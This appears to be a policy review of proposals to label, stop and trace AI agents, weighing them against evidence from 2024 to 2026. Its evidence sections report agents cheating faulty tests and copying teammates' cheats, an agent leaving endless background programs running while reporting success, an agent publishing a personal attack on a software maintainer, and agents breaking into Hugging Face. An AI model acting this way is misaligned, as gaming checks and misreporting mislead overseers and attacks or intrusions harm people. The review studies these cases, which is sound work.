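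Mitchell and colleagues surveyed the benefits and risks that companies, researchers and journalists attribute to agents, and reasoned about how each changes with the level of autonomy. They did not measure harm. Their evidence makes a good case that risk rises with autonomy, but it gives weaker support to their claim that no safeguard could make the top level acceptable. The limit they propose is also hard to apply now that AI writes so much software. Desai and Riedl cite Anthropic's report that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software. Mitchell and colleagues object only to agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so they would allow an agent confined to a sealed test environment, though its safety would depend on whether it could get out.

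### Existing law, and the law on dogs

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a general case against all such schemes. He does not discuss Zittrain's article, but he rejects its premise that a new technology calls for early rules. He sees a pattern from the printing press to the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. He would rely on the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. Fraud committed with an AI agent is still fraud, and courts already know how to compensate people for injuries.

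Dickinson gives several reasons why early rules go wrong. Lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge they would need to predict how a technology will develop. Large companies have more at stake in the details than the public does, so they tend to shape the rules to their own advantage. Once a rule is in place, the procedures for changing it are so slow that agencies leave it alone, which can lock in an early design. He thinks new laws should be rare, modest and general.

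*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, applies a similar argument to agents. It argues that nobody can foresee all the complications, however long a paper they write, so it is better to start from the existing law of agency and revise it as problems appear.

The history of agent labels gives this some support. If lawmakers had made labels compulsory when Zittrain's article appeared in July 2024, they would have had to pick a format ten months before engineers announced the first drafts of Web Bot Auth. The danger is smaller for Zittrain's own plan, because he would take the standards from engineers and encourage their use by capping liability. A compulsory register like Hadfield's carries more risk, since large companies could afford it more easily than small ones.

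Zittrain's answer to those who would leave agents to the courts is that a lawsuit needs a defendant. He has developed it at Harvard with Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law, and the AI scientist Joshua Joseph, in a proposal that borrows from the law on dogs. As Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains, medieval English law treated animals differently according to how dangerous they were and whether anyone owned them. The three men ask the same two questions about AI systems:

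| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents with no one in charge |

Their example of a Pomeranian is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The city was plainly responsible for the chatbot, even though nobody at City Hall wrote those answers. Pit bulls need closer regulation, but they also have owners who can pay for the damage. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette that the victim of a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but after a wolf bite "there's no one to sue" (Roden, 2026, *A canine law provides a framework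 for leashing AI*).

Existing law can therefore handle much of the left-hand column, and Zittrain and Dickinson largely agree on this. They differ over the right-hand column. A label that leads to an agent's owner can move the agent from the right-hand column to the left, where ordinary liability works, though it does not make the agent any safer. Some agents would remain in the right-hand column, because a label is no help if the owner has disappeared or has no money.

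Farrar's example of something close to a wolf is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, the open-source platform where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote their paper. The agents surprised their makers, but everyone could identify the company behind them, so they were more like a pit bull that had slipped its leash. In such cases, Hadfield's question of what an owner should have foreseen is harder than identifying the owner.

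### Who decides which agents get in

A website that can recognise agents can also exclude them, even if they do no harm. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues that people need a legal right to use the tools of their choice, including agents, to reach their data and the online services they depend on. He is head of policy at Imbue, which makes tools for building agents and would benefit from such a right.

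He starts from an imbalance between companies and their customers. Airlines use AI to find the highest fare a customer will pay, and social networks use it to keep people scrolling. An agent loyal to its user could compare fares across airlines or filter the feed, but the companies whose power it would reduce decide whether it can access their services. Boulos says that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and Salesforce changed its terms to stop outside search tools from using data in Slack, its messaging service. Competition law helps only where a company abuses a monopoly, but blocking is common across the industry. Laws against discrimination don't help either, because the companies block everyone's agents alike.

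Congress has considered a much narrower measure, the bipartisan ACCESS Act. It would make large platforms provide an interface through which agents could check what personal data a platform holds and possibly remove it. As Boulos describes it, the bill would not give an agent the right to shop.

Amazon and Perplexity are in a legal dispute over this. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon sued it in November 2025, accusing it of secretly entering customers' accounts and disguising the agent's activity as human browsing. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions has the customer's permissions and does not have to identify itself. In March 2026 a court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Desai and Riedl describe it as covering both using Comet's shopping agent on Amazon's site and concealing it. Such an order restrains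 one side while a case continues but does not decide the case.

Each company has a reasonable point. Amazon has to protect its customers' accounts and deal with mistaken orders, which is harder if it can't tell who placed them. But it also has its own shopping agent, Rufus, which it expected to add $10 billion in sales in 2025, so it has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. Amazon has also been on the other side of the question. Desai and Riedl cite a January 2026 report that other retailers had objected to an Amazon shopping tool collecting information from their websites.

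The court relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which Robert Morris was convicted for his worm. The Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation, so much depends on whose authorisation counts when a customer allows access but the website's operator doesn't. Dickinson uses the Act as a case study of what goes wrong with laws written for a particular technology.

The case is awkward for Zittrain because he wants agents that shop around for their users, but Amazon could use his label to identify those agents and turn them away. Number plates go together with a public right to drive on the roads, but website owners have no general duty to let anyone's agent through. Labels could therefore be combined with access rights, so that agents would have to identify themselves and large platforms could refuse them for fraud or for overloading the site, but not for competing.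 Someone would still have to judge whether a platform's stated reason was the real one.

Number plates help privacy more than access, because they keep the user's name from the website. But if an agent shows the same number to a pharmacy, a newspaper and a dating service, the three can combine their records to profile its user, and a single purchase may reveal their name. A different number for each site would prevent this, but then only the intermediary could tell that one bot was harassing someone on several sites.

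Whoever issues the numbers could also become a gatekeeper. If most websites required a number, anyone the issuer refused could no longer send an agent to those sites. Web Bot Auth avoids this by having no registry, but this makes dishonest operators harder to trace.

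## Where the positions part, and what the evidence since 2024 shows

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much anonymity to give up in return for accountability. Others depend on facts that nobody could check in July 2024: whether agents run unattended and disrupt one another, whether they carry labels when no rule requires it, whether a victim can find the person behind a harmful agent, and whether there is still time to make rules that work.

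### Agents left running

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, who describe the experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), built the agents with OpenClaw and ran each one continuously on its own virtual machine. Every agent had an email account, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands on its machine. The software prompted each agent to look for work every 30 minutes, and agents could also schedule jobs for later.

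One test was whether a stranger could draw the agents into a task with no end. The researchers tried four ways:

1. They asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. It checked for about three minutes and stopped.
2. They asked Ash to watch a file that its own checks would keep changing. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the job was done. Asked about doing the same for ten files, it listed the problems, including that the programs would be hard to kill later, but left the existing ones running.
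3. They had Ash compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
4. They told both agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question.

The preprint and web version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) give conflicting accounts of the fourth attempt. The preprint reports that the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The web version reports that it lasted about an hour on 8 February, until the agents cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The hour is the safer figure because the web version links to the logs. Even 60,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, would cost little to generate.

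The background programs are better evidence for Zittrain than the conversation, and both versions agree about them. One person's passing request led the agent to start permanent programs on somebody else's server, and the agent then reported success and moved on. This is close to what Zittrain meant by setting an agent running and forgetting it, except that the operator had not made the request.

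Other parts of the study point the opposite way. The agents were free to act unprompted but seldom did, and they usually asked people for detailed instructions. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. They looked for one clear example of each failure and did not try to measure how often it happens.

Most commercial agents come with a way to stop them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they could act without supervision. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Even where an agent can be stopped, somebody has to remember that it is running.

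### Cheating that spreads

Zittrain's other fear was that agents that behave sensibly alone would produce bad results together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a version of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. An agent could pass only by writing code to fool the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

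When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

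Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

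The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The variation gives some support to Desai and Riedl, who would rely on developers to build agents well, because training may explain part of it. But a developer who tested the other models one at a time would have seen little wrong with them.

Labels would not have prevented any of this, because the agents already knew whose work they were reading. Tracing might help someone find the original cheat and delete it before others copied it. Warnings worked best. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but only 12 did so when an honest agent had posted a warning, and two after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

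Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that bad behaviour can pass between agents, but they provide little evidence about how often it starts in ordinary use or whether it would spread among agents that shop or send email. Neither study found anything on the scale of the flash crash.

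### How many agents carry labels

Without a legal requirement, most companies have not made their agents easy to recognise. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosure, either to users or to the other people an agent deals with, for 21 of the 30 agents. Websites fared little better:

| How the agent appears to websites | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Its maker publishes a stable name and network addresses that a website can check | 7 |
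| It resembles an ordinary person using the Chrome browser | 6 |
| It signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the one that signed its requests. Three of the 30 could watermark the pictures or other media they generated, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *Second Key Update* (2025) that people can remove or forge such marks with fairly simple processing.

These counts come from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from observing the agents, so some agents may disclose more than their makers have documented. Only four developers sent substantial comments. The counts also predate most of the progress on Web Bot Auth, the protocol for signing requests. They still cast doubt on the hope that companies will label their agents simply because it is good practice.

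The large counts of web traffic also don't measure what share of their traffic agents now sign. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) compares two of these counts. The security company Imperva attributed more than 53% of its customers' traffic in 2025 to automated programs, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over a fifth of the web, put the figure at 57.5% of page requests in June 2026. Neither count separates agents from other bots, so neither provides the total agent traffic needed to calculate the signed share.

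Chowdhury built a system in which a website checks an agent's signature, its stated purpose and any payment due, and found that it added only 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request. Incentives are a bigger obstacle to signing than this delay. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026, new websites would by default block AI training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising. A company that identifies its agent may then lose access that a disguised competitor keeps, so the gatekeeper problem that Boulos feared works directly against Zittrain's plan.

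Chowdhury would reverse the incentive by giving signed agents benefits that unsigned ones cannot have, such as access to articles their users already subscribe to. Like Zittrain's liability cap, this would reward labelling rather than punish its absence. But Chowdhury accepts that no website can force a visitor to sign.

Websites may be able to recognise agents anyway. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to decoy sites with various defences between January and May 2026. Some got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from human visitors, and from one another, by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Trying to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot, because the disguise left combinations of details that no normal browser has.

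This weakens the objection that an unlabelled agent can always pass for a person, but does not remove it. The researchers used their own computers to represent human visitors, and the public's browsers are far more varied. Agent makers can also adapt once they know how their agents are detected. Most importantly, recognising the software does not identify the person using it. A website may not be able to distinguish two people running the same agent on similar machines, even if only one of them means harm.

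### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on its blog, accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. This is the nearest real case to the harassment bot that Zittrain had imagined, though nobody appears to have paid for the attack.

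A label identifying the agent as an AI would have told Shambaugh nothing new. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he already knew the attack was written by an AI agent and not by an obsessive person who might hurt him. But he had no way to reach whoever was running the agent. He asked the public for help, and a reader showed him how to reconstruct the agent's activity from its public record on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This suggested that the agent was running by itself, but it did not reveal who its operator was.

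Nobody ever traced the operator, who eventually came forward but remained anonymous. In a later post, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh reports that the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator said it ran on an isolated machine under its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six more days. Its activity on GitHub stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

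Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are one well-informed person's estimates, and he notes that the operator had reasons to play down their part. He also thinks that which explanation is true matters less than people suppose, because either way somebody can now produce a personal attack with little effort and be hard to find.

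Of the remedies, Shambaugh most needed tracing in this case. He has since called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable. If GitHub had been required to keep a verified name for each agent's operator, a court could have ordered it to release the name, as in Zittrain's number-plate scheme. The model companies' records would have been less useful because the operator had spread the work among those companies.

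A one-day time limit would have ended the agent's long run but not prevented the attack, which came in the first eight hours. The operator could also have renewed the limit without checking on the agent. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". Zittrain's plan depends on people thinking about the alerts they receive, but this operator had told the agent not to ask.

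The case also counts against the view that good training by developers will deal with most bad behaviour. The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down, but Shambaugh found no sign of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards. A few lines of boastful English may have been enough to produce the agent's behaviour.

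The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face poses the opposite problem, which is keeping agents out rather than tracing them. A label might have helped Hugging Face work out sooner whom to call, if the agents had carried one into the systems they entered, but it would not have stopped them from getting in. Websites check signatures on requests that arrive in the ordinary way, and intruders avoid those checks. Limits on where the agents could connect, enforced by the company running them, would have addressed the problem more directly.

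### How early it still is

In arguing for haste, Zittrain assumed that agents were about to become common. The security company HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or roughly 80-fold, according to Fortune (2026). But it started from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same research, reports that agents still accounted for a tiny percentage of total traffic in 2025.

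Larger figures often include automated traffic other than agents. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) announced an "agentic Internet" because more than half of traffic is now non-human. Yet 52% of the requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were made to collect training data, which is not what Zittrain meant by an agent. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026, but its definition includes programs that only crawl and index pages. Both companies sell tools for managing bots, so they have a reason to make the numbers sound dramatic.

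Counts of agents and their users have similar problems. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, but Shambaugh cites an early estimate by researchers at Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, though experimenting can involve very little use.

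Agents have spread quickly as products but still account for a small part of web activity. There is also room for early rules because almost all of the 30 agents in the index depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If those three companies made labels and time limits a condition of using their models, they could reach most of the commercial market without a new law. Those conditions would not reach an agent like MJ Rathbun if its operator switched to a model that anyone can download, and the three companies would become gatekeepers.

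### The rules that followed the flash crash

Regulators have already tried close equivalents of all three remedies in the stock market. After the flash crash of May 2010, the SEC approved rules for halting trading, identifying large traders and tracing orders, though some took far longer than others.

| Remedy | Market rule | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Automatic pauses in single shares | 5 weeks to approval |
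| Labelling | Identification numbers for large traders | Nearly 15 months to adoption |
| Tracing | A common record of every order, the Consolidated Audit Trail | 26 months to adoption, 10 years to the first reports |

The first pauses stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced them with limits above and below each share's recent price, which move as that price changes. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall in the index to a 7% fall.

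In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, these rules stopped the whole market for 15 minutes on four separate days, and it reopened each time. Nobody can know what would have happened without the stops. On 24 August 2015, the limits on individual securities caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, and some of the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. The exchanges later changed how trading resumes. A stopping rule can therefore cause trouble when it goes off in hundreds of places at once, which would also be a danger with agents that other agents depend on. Regulators and exchanges revised these rules repeatedly, which partly answers Dickinson's warning that early rules tend to stay as they are.

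The numbers for large traders work much like Zittrain's number plates. Anyone who trades above a set volume must register with the SEC, which issues a number that brokers attach to the trader's records and the public never sees. The SEC had proposed the rule in April 2010, a few weeks before the crash, but still took over a year to adopt it.

Tracing took by far the longest to put in place. The SEC adopted the audit trail in July 2012 and approved a detailed plan in November 2016, and brokers began reporting share trades to it in June 2020. It lets regulators follow an order across exchanges without the slow reconstruction that the flash crash had required. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, because a database of them all would be a tempting target. Critics of identity binding for agents had given the same warning.

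All this happened in a setting unusually well suited to rules. Orders reach an American exchange through registered brokers, who can lose their licences, and the exchange can refuse to trade. It can enforce a pause without anyone's cooperation, just as a router can drop an expired packet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, separates systems in which organisations agree to common rules from open environments with no central authority. A stock exchange is a system of the first kind, while most of the web is an open environment.

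The comparison with financial markets supports acting early on tracing in particular, because tracing took a decade to set up even among licensed firms that already kept detailed records. It gives less reason to expect a general time limit on agents to work, because the internet has no exchange that can stop them all. Cloud providers, payment companies and large platforms can each stop the agents that depend on them, so rules modelled on the market's would have to start with those companies.
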